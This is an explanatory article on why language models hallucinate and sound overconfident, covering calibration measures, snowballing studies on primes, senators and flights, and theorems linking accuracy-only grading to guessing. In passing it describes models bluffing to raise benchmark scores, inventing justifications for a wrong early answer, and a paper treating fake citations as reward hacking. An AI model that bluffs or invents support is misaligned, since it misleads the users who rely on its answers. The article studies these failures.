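# Why language models give wrong answers with confidence, and how to tell early commitment from other causes

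## How a language model arrives at an answer, and what can make it wrong and sure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by writing text. Some of it is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the true ones. A model may also assign 90% confidence to answers that are right much less than 90% of the time, or keep its first answer after a user has given good evidence against it. Researchers have proposed causes in what the model learned, how its developers trained and graded it, and how it writes its answers. Experiments can partly separate these causes, but to understand the experiments, readers need to know how a model produces text and how researchers measure its confidence.

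### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks one token. The program then adds that token to the text, and the longer text becomes the input to the next step. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write the probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, as a product over the steps:

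P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The terms to the right of each bar matter most for what follows. The third token depends on the prompt and on the first two tokens, which the model wrote. If an answer opens with "Yes", the model computes the probabilities for every later token from a text that contains "Yes". The model can still correct itself later, as Zhang, Press and colleagues saw GPT-4 do in a few cases (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023), but in ordinary generation the earlier token stays in the text.

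The step from scores to probabilities has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. The probability of token i is exp(sᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where s stands for the score. Take three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A lower temperature stretches the differences between the scores and a higher one shrinks them:

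| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.47 bits |

Entropy, in the last column, measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability. For three tokens, it peaks at 1.58 bits, when each has a third.

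Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so in the example greedy decoding picks the token with score 2 in every row. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which do change with temperature. The lowest-scoring token comes up about once in 63 draws at temperature 0.5 and nearly once in five at temperature 2. This randomness adds errors when the top token leads to the true answer, but when a lower-scoring token does, sampling will sometimes find it and greedy decoding never will.

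### Falsehood, overconfidence and rigidity

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

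A model is overconfident when its confidence, in words or in probabilities, exceeds how often it is right. Overconfidence is a property of a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show that 90% confidence was too high. A model is rigid when it keeps to an answer or a line of reasoning even though the evidence calls for a change.

These failures often occur together, but each can occur alone. A model that gives a wrong date and says it is 20% sure has hallucinated, but it is not overconfident if one in five of its answers at that level is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) would not call that reply a hallucination, because it reserves the word for confident errors. The wider definition separates falsity from confidence, which is more useful for asking what causes each. A model can also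 be overconfident in a true answer. If it gives 100 answers at 99% confidence and gets 80 right, it was too confident in those 80 as well.

A model can be rigid without being overconfident or wrong. Suppose it picks option A over option B with 60% confidence, then learns that an independent adviser, who is right nine times in ten, chose B. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.17, which is a probability of 14%. A model that reports 14% but still answers A is rigid, even though its confidence is correct and A will be true in one in seven such cases. A model that is overconfident in its first answer also won't necessarily defend it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that the same models clung to their first choices and also gave too much weight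 to advice that contradicted them.

### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that a fraction t of the answers it gives with confidence t are right. Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds, because a calibrated model will still get three in ten answers wrong when it is 70% confident, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration*.

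The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model gives only 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right, the error is 0.20. If it also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the difference in the second bin is zero, so the error drops to 0.10. Because the differences are absolute, the measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. An underconfident model that gave 50% confidence to answers that were right 70% of the time would also score 0.20.

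Researchers can also use temperature to rescale a model's scores after the fact, so that its confidence matches its record on a set of test questions. For Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, Kumaran and colleagues found that the best temperature on a two-option geography quiz was 3.3. A lead of 2 in the scores means 88% confidence at temperature 1 but only 65% at 3.3. The raw probabilities were therefore much too extreme, though rescaling them did not change any answers.

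Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It runs from 0.5, no better than chance, to 1, a perfect separation. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with good calibration, a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, a model that abstained to bring errors down to 5% had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

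Hu and colleagues separate confidence, which concerns one specific answer, from uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all possible answers. Entropy measures this spread, but entropy over tokens can be a misleading measure of uncertainty about answers. If a model asked for the capital of France splits its probability between "Paris" and "paris", the token entropy is above zero even though both tokens give the same answer.

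### Five candidate causes

The simplest explanation for a wrong answer is a knowledge gap: the model has not learned the fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, so no way of reading its probabilities would give the right answer. But models also give wrong answers when they have learned the fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found quiz questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then looked for harmless changes to the prompt that made it fail on them. They also tried to correct errors by steering, which means adjusting the network's internal activity. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts that the model had shown it could produce, and less than 8% of the errors on facts that it had not. Most errors remained in both groups, but the difference suggests that the two groups are different kinds of error.

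A second possible cause is the incentive to guess. Developers train and compare models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models tuned to do well on such tests learn to bluff, as students do. This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it lacked the answer in the first place.

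A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it examples of good replies and reward it for replies that people or automatic graders prefer. According to Hu and colleagues, base models are often well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy, but post-training weakens this match by pushing the model towards a single highly rated response. Their claim is about calibration, not the number of false statements a model makes. Kalai and colleagues credit some post-training methods with reducing hallucinations such as common misconceptions, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of training on human feedback as still under debate. Post-training could therefore reduce the number of false statements a model makes while also making its confidence a less reliable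 guide to accuracy.

Decoding can also produce a wrong answer when the model gave some probability to a right one. Random sampling may pick an unlikely token. Greedy decoding may also fail if the right answer has the highest total probability but splits it over several spellings, so that the single token of a wrong answer ranks first. This may be why surveys attribute errors to opposite settings. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns mainly about high temperature, while *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists greedy decoding and low temperature among the causes. The latter adds that an early error can spread, because each token changes the probabilities of the next.

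That last point is closely related to the fifth cause, early commitment. A model settles on an answer before it has done the reasoning or received the information that would justify it, then makes what follows fit that answer. For example, a chatbot may deny that a number is prime and then invent factors for it. Decoding explains how the model came to produce a particular token, while early commitment is about how an answer influences everything after it, whether or not the choice of token was a fluke.

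### What each cause predicts

Four changes to an experiment can help test these explanations. The first is resampling, which means asking the same question many times in fresh conversations while the decoder draws at random. The second is stating a penalty for errors in the prompt. For example, a prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and minus 100 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only above about 99% confidence. The third is asking a second time with the model's first answer hidden behind a placeholder, and comparing the result with a second try in which the answer stays visible. The fourth is making the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

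| Cause | Resample | Raise the stated penalty | Hide the first answer | Reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Assorted wrong answers, or one learned falsehood each time; the right answer only by luck | Perhaps more abstention, no more right answers | Another guess, no more accurate | No help in recalling a missing fact |
| Incentives to guess | An answer on nearly every try, even where the answers conflict | More abstention, if the model applies the stated rule | No reason for a difference | Still a guess where "I don't know" was the honest reply |
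| Damaged calibration | More agreement between tries than accuracy warrants | Too little abstention for the penalty | No reason for a difference | Confidence may stay too high even if accuracy improves |
| Decoding | The right answer in a good share of tries; a majority vote may recover it | No reason for a difference | A fresh draw, equally likely to differ with the first answer in view | No steady gain, since more tokens mean more draws |
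| Early commitment | Little help where the opening hardly varies | Little effect once the answer is in the text | More changes of answer, including corrections | Fewer errors, unless the model settled on its answer before the reasoning began |

The entries are tendencies, and several have exceptions. Resampling is the natural test for a knowledge gap, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable answer. The three birthdays fit that description. But consistent answers don't show that the model knows the fact. Simhi and colleagues allow for errors in which a model lacks the fact but is still certain, possibly because it memorised something false, and such a model would give the same wrong answer on every try.

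Resampling also can't separate a knowledge gap from an incentive to guess, because a model with an incentive to guess a birthday lacks the correct date too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a way around this, which is to compare questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer to either kind, but the honest reply differs, so a difference in behaviour is hard to attribute to ability.

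Stating a penalty for wrong answers is only an indirect test of whether training rewarded guessing. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists what a model needs in order to follow such a rule: abstention must be an available reply, and the model must have a usable estimate of its probability of being right and apply the threshold to that estimate. If any of these is missing, abstention may stay flat or even fall as the penalty rises, whatever training rewarded. A model that learned to guess throughout training may well keep guessing when one sentence in a prompt asks it not to. A rise in abstention is also ambiguous, because merely naming abstention as a permitted reply can cause it. A cleaner experiment would keep the wording fixed and vary only the size of the penalty.

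Asking a model to reason before it answers delays the answer and also gives the model more computation to work it out. If this improves results on a problem that takes several steps, it shows that answering immediately hurt accuracy, but not how much the model would have adjusted its later text to fit a wrong start. On factual questions, reasoning first can make results worse. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucination or weakened abstention. A knowledge gap combined with an incentive to guess would produce that pattern, but early commitment to the first token would not.

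Of the four predictions, the one about hiding the first answer is the most distinctive, because only early commitment gives a clear reason for the model's own earlier words to matter. Still, a model that relies on a visible first answer is behaving sensibly if the answer came from careful work that the model does not repeat, because the answer is then evidence. The test is therefore strongest when the model chose its first answer quickly, without working it out.

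### Three uses of the word "commitment"

Some of the research on these causes uses "commitment" for things other than early commitment. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "commit" to mean giving an answer instead of abstaining. Before the model has written anything, they compare the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer with the highest among tokens that would begin something like "I don't know". The result describes a decision whether to answer. It cannot show the model fitting later text to a choice already made, because there is no output yet.

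*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses "commitment" for the step at which the model emits its answer and one token is chosen over the alternatives. This sense of the word takes for granted that the model will answer, and concerns which answer it gives and how the probability was distributed at that step. In the list of causes, it is closest to decoding, although the sharpness of the distribution also depends on post-training.

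*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, in which a model fixes its answer early and spends the rest of its reasoning rationalising it. Only this is early commitment as defined above. Zhang and colleagues describe a closely related problem, in which the fixed answer is a visible "Yes" or "No" at the start of the reply. In the cases Gai and colleagues study, the model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. They also found premature confidence in reasoning that ended in correct answers, where it was again associated with more logical flaws.

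A model can commit early in this sense without high confidence. In medicine, clinicians call settling on a diagnosis too soon "premature closure". Hu and colleagues note that a model may express low confidence in a diagnosis and still give it, because its training favours responsiveness. If the model then treats each new symptom as support for that diagnosis, it has committed early without being overconfident at the start.

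Incentives and early commitment can both contribute to the errors in the same example. Incentives act during training and shape how the model behaves on all questions, while early commitment acts within one answer or conversation. Rewards for responsiveness can explain why the model named a diagnosis when it should have asked for another test. Having named that diagnosis can explain why it then misread the next test result. A developer who rewarded abstention might prevent the first mistake, and a user who hid the early diagnosis might prevent the second. If either fix worked, that wouldn't be evidence against the other explanation.

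## Yes-or-no questions answered before the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues gave the first clear statement of the early-commitment explanation in 2023. They showed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often supported a wrong answer with claims that the same models rejected in a separate conversation, and they called this hallucination snowballing. Their results support early commitment as an explanation for the justification, but the wrong answer itself may have simpler explanations.

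### Primes, senators and flights

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 questions. For the first set, they picked prime numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked whether each was prime. When they asked about 10733, GPT-4 said no and gave the factorisation 3 × 3577, which equals 10731. For the second set, they asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, using only pairs that no senator fits. GPT-4 said yes for New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. For the third set, they listed twelve one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether any series of flights led from one city to another, when none did. In one case GPT-4 gave a five-flight route from city F to city I that included a flight from K to G, which was not on the list.

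The prompts didn't ask for any particular format, and the models answered first anyway. The opening token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Many of those answers were wrong:

| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | False justifications the model later rejected | Wrong answers after "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
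| Primes | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 30.6% | 68.6% | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |

Every question in a set has the same right answer, so the error rates mostly measure how strongly each model leaned towards one answer, not whether it could tell a prime from a composite number. A model that said "No" to every prime question without calculating anything would get them all wrong. On whole numbers chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000, the same habit would be right about 89% of the time, because only about 11% of those numbers are prime.

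That may be why GPT-4 did worse than the weaker ChatGPT. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) reused the three sets with an explicit instruction to answer yes or no first, and got an equally odd ranking. GPT-4 was wrong 86% of the time, Llama-2 70B 84%, Llama-2 7B 57% and RedPajama 3B 39%. The models probably had different default answers, since the smallest is unlikely to be the best at arithmetic and political history.

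### Asking about the false claim on its own

After a model gave a wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues asked the same model in a new conversation about the claim it had used as support, for example whether 10733 is divisible by 3. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

Without this check, a false supporting claim would look like a knowledge gap. If GPT-4 had simply learned the wrong college for Hale, it should have repeated the mistake. But in the new conversation, it said that Hale's college was Bowdoin. The model could produce the right fact, so something about the first conversation led it to write a false one. The most likely cause is the "Yes" it had already written.

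The check can show that a model knew its justification was false, but not that it knew the right answer. A model can know that 3 does not divide 10733 without knowing that 10733 is prime. Zhang and colleagues also tested only false claims, so a model inclined to say "No" to any divisibility question would have passed without doing the division. On the primes, ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its false factorisations, so poor arithmetic remains a possible explanation for most of them. The senator cases are more convincing when the model volunteered the correct college, as it did with Hale.

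### Why the first word is wrong

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when the prompt leads the model to state its answer before explaining it and the problem needs more sequential work than the network can do in producing one token. The second condition rests on theory. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a limited amount of computation per token. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, that computation isn't enough to determine whether a number is prime or trace routes through a set of flights once the number or the set is large enough. The theory does not establish whether a five-digit number or twelve flights is large enough. It also does not cover the senator questions, which require a search through memory, and GPT-4 got 87% of those wrong.

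Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed most of the errors. The average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4, and both models got every senator question right. The models could evidently answer most of the questions. But the added sentence also gave them more tokens to compute with, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from delaying the answer.

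Snowballing also occurred in the remaining errors. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then used the invented flight in its later reasoning. GPT-4 still made 58 errors across the three sets, and in 55 of them it gave a false claim that it rejected when asked separately.

Changing the decoding method had almost no effect on the error rate. GPT-4's average was 83.4% with greedy decoding and 81.7% at temperature 0.9. In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues added a third model, LLaMA2-70B-chat, which rejected 94% of its own false claims. They also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the one with the highest total probability. In principle, it could drop a text that opened with the wrong word once the explanation became implausible, but snowballing persisted. These results are evidence against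 unlucky sampling as the cause. If the model had given the right opening word much of the probability, sampling at temperature 0.9 would have produced it more often.

The wrong first word has at least two possible explanations. The model may not have been able to do enough computation before writing it. Or it may have learned from human writing and post-training that replies to such questions open with "Yes" or "No", and written the one it uses by default. Early commitment can't explain the first word, because it can begin only with the justification that follows. Since 10733 is prime, a model that has written that it is not can only retract the answer, stop, or make up a factorisation.

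Whatever inside the network made "No" likely might also have made a factorisation likely, without the written word having any effect. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the word itself had an effect, because the model wrote both the answer and the justification. An experimenter can test this by writing the wrong answer for the model.

### Errors planted by the experimenter

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models that don't write a chain of thought by default. Tsui placed the same error either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, the error was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model corrected the error when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when it was in the model's own reply.

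To measure the difference, Tsui divides the model's accuracy when the error is in its own reply by its accuracy when the error is in the user's message, then subtracts the result from one. A score of 0 means that the location made no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovered from an error in its own reply. The average was 0.645, so the location did matter. The models' earlier leanings can't explain the errors, because Tsui chose them. A knowledge gap can't explain the difference either, because the models could often correct the same errors when they appeared elsewhere.

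It is less clear why the location mattered. An error in the user's message also gives the model a fresh turn, whereas an error in its own reply makes it continue from a sentence that may look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the fresh turn from the effect of whose message contains the error. Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error cut the measure by 89.3% on average. For Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, average accuracy rose from 12% to 87%, slightly above the same model's score with reasoning on. The wrong text made the model likely to continue in the same direction but did not force it to.

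Tsui attributes the habit to post-training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. In several common collections, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However". Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the measure by 76%.

Planted errors are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to fix, and it is far below the 67% and 87% found by Zhang and colleagues, who chose questions whose false justifications were easy to check and then asked about one specific claim. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* shows that the effect exists but doesn't estimate what share of all hallucinations it causes. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error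 in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) supports the same reading. Models answered some questions correctly under a plain prompt but wrongly under one designed to induce snowballing, while they still answered others correctly, and milder prompts produced fewer such errors.

### Do errors compound with length?

If one wrong token invites more, long answers might seem hopeless. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace the best-known version of this worry to a 2023 post by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Suppose that each token has a probability e of being wrong. The probability that all n tokens are right is then

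P(all right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting 100 tokens right in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 500 tokens it is below 1%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run drops to s. If p is the accuracy per step, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, which implies that small gains in accuracy allow much longer runs.

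The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, regardless of what came before it, and that no error can be repaired. Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the uniform rate. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and treat these as the key tokens, where a serious mistake can happen. If 9 tokens in 100 carry a 1% risk and the rest carry none, a 100-token text has a 91% chance of being perfect, compared with 37% if every token carries that risk. This example is optimistic because they expect the error rate on key tokens to be high. If the 9% share holds as the text grows, a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens and a 40% chance of being perfect, so the decay is slower but still exponential. Their stronger conclusion, that reliability can level off, requires the number of key tokens to stop growing. They offer this as a hypothesis,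 and they have not measured all the parts of their model together on any one test.

The difficulty of each step also matters, so a single per-step error rate means little across very different tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Even the best model in their main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no errors over 15 turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that when models from the same Qwen3 family wrote out a counter and raised it by one at each step, the counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

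Errors are also not independent, because earlier ones make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when the history was fully correct, but they did worse the more errors it contained, and increasing model size did not fix this. The comparison holds the length of the conversation fixed, so length alone can't be the cause. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests one reason: a model may detect that the text so far is faulty and continue with more errors, even where the next step does not depend on the faulty part.

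This kind of dependence doesn't affect the 0.37 probability of a perfect run, however, because it only matters after a first error. It does affect how bad an imperfect text becomes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that, in long factual answers, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. Over the same range, the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%, which means the rate after an unsupported claim fell from roughly 80% to 50%. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but the larger model continued its errors less often. The ratio grew because the rate of fresh errors fell by a larger proportion.

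Some of that ratio must reflect knowledge gaps, since a model that lacks one fact about an obscure person probably lacks others. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, then adjusted the model's probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the follow-on errors. The result suggests that some of these errors are avoidable, although the adjustment used a stronger model as its reference and so brought in outside information.

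The weakest assumption is that errors are permanent. Tsui's "Wait" experiment shows models recovering from errors already in their replies. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still treats declining reliability in longer outputs as a real problem, but it counts an output as acceptable if it falls within a set distance of the reference. That standard is closer to what most users need than one that requires every token to be correct.

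### Answer first or reasoning first in newer models

The 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are long out of date, and one of the two conditions for snowballing has been weakening. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in the time it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate without writing any reasoning. The length was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and for frontier models it has doubled roughly every 373 days, with a wide margin of error. Some questions that once needed written steps may now be solvable in the computation that produces the first word.

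A clean test of order has the model write both an answer and its reasoning in each condition and changes only which comes first, as the paired prompts in *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) do. Many studies instead compare reasoning with no reasoning, which mostly measures the value of extra computation. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) makes both kinds of comparison for diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a text out of order. On 247 school maths questions, the model got 45.7% right when it gave only the answer. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 72.9% right when it could fill in tokens in any order and 85.4% when it had to fill them in from left to right in blocks of 32. The finished text has reasoning followed by an answer in both of these conditions, so the 12.5-point gap between them is better evidence that settling an answer early does harm than the gap between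 reasoning and no reasoning. However, working in order may also have improved the reasoning itself.

For ordinary models, the benefit of reasoning first depends on the task. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), models labeled an item and supported the label with evidence from a document. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it gave the label first, and Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference. This fits Zhang and colleagues' second condition, since such tasks need careful reading more than a long series of steps. On visual questions, *PRISM-Bench* (2025) found that reasoning first raised one model's score by almost 9 points, lowered another's by about 4 and left two others essentially unchanged. Order can also matter when a question has no right answer. When *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three models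 for opinions on affordable housing, explaining first gave the same choice as answering directly in only 65% to 79% of cases.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, reports a much larger effect on a single question. Someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. With reasoning mode off and a ten-line prompt that told it to work through the situation first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" in all 100 trials. When Jo put the same instructions inside a 60-line prompt for an interview-coaching product, which also told the model to lead with specifics, it succeeded in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the failures to the model answering before it reasoned. But the long prompt also imposed a persona and a word limit, and the gap between the two profiles shows that order wasn't the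 only influence. In a separate test, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked out that the car had to be there too, and ended by advising the user to drive. Jo calls the reasoning in that reply a rationalisation of the opening answer, but because the reply reversed that answer, it looks more like the format produced a wrong answer that the model then corrected.

Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought before replying, which removes the first condition. These models also cope better with errors already in the text. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Tsui's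 measure was small for reasoning models and sometimes slightly negative, and a negative value means that a model recovered better from errors in its own replies than from the user's. Neither paper reran the prime, senator and flight questions, but given their results, the 2023 pattern is a poor description of a model with reasoning on. It is still a reasonable warning about models with reasoning off and prompts that demand the conclusion first.

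A model that reasons before answering can still start badly. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B was more likely to end with a wrong answer when the first step of its reasoning already pointed to one, across several levels of difficulty. This correlation could arise because some questions within each level are harder than others. But if the first step itself makes a wrong answer more likely, the model is committing early in its chain of thought instead of with a visible "Yes", and a reader who checks only whether the reasoning comes before the answer would miss it.

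## Scoring rules that reward guessing

Early commitment can't explain why GPT-4 answered the prime, senator and flight questions instead of saying that it was unsure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) offers an explanation. It argues that learning to predict text makes a base model produce falsehoods about facts it has no way of working out, and that tests that reward guessing then discourage developers from training those falsehoods away.

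### Why predicting text produces falsehoods

The first part compares two tasks, which are writing valid text and telling valid text from invalid text. Take all the plausible texts a model could write and divide them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The model's generation error is the total probability it gives to E. For the sorting task, draw half the examples from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors, and half at random from E. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem then states:

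generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two comes from the two ways sorting can fail. In the first, the model gives an invalid text a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

In the second case, the model gives valid texts too little probability. Suppose texts below the threshold make up 10% of the training text, and so 5% of the sorting test. A model that matches the training text overall must produce texts below the threshold about 10% of the time. It gives each of these texts a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that 10%. The rest must be errors. The last term, δ, allows for an imperfect match. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the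 training text gives them.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or 0.5%. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorting rule rejects every date, including the right one. If the valid examples, which make up half the test, all give the right date, the rule gets them all wrong and the other half right, for a sorting error of 50%. Here δ is zero, so the theorem gives a generation error of at least 99.5%. The true figure is 364/365, or 99.7%.

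### Facts that appear once

A second theorem applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A base model's hallucination rate on these facts should be at least roughly the share of them in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The proof uses the facts seen once to estimate how many facts the data missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. It doesn't depend on models being unable to remember a fact from a single mention. Suppose ten sentences in the data give birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two each give the birthday of someone who appears nowhere else. Two of the ten are one-off mentions, so the estimate is that 20% of further birthday questions will be about people who aren't in the data.

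The model can only guess at dates it never saw in training. Because training can't depend on those dates, the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* can treat the true date as if it were chosen at random after training. No rule for sorting true dates from false ones will then beat a coin toss on average. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses only at the rest. Its error rate is close to the same share, so the bound can't be improved by much.

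In full, with s for the share of facts seen once and N for the number of training examples, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

generation error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term matters when there is little data. With a million examples it is 11.8 percentage points, so a 20% share guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million it is 1.5 points, and the guarantee rises to 18%.

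The theorem also assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each can be written in only one way, and that the questions in the training data come from the same distribution as the questions people later ask. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic. They expect the true error rate to be higher where it fails or where the training text contains errors.

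The assumption about δ matters most for chatbots. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in a base model, because if the total probability above the threshold were too high or too low, rescaling it would reduce the training loss. They call this a weak form of calibration, but it concerns how well the model matches its training text, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Post-training can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper that a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know". Its δ is large because "I don't know" appears far more often in its replies than in ordinary text. The theorem therefore doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in an assistant.

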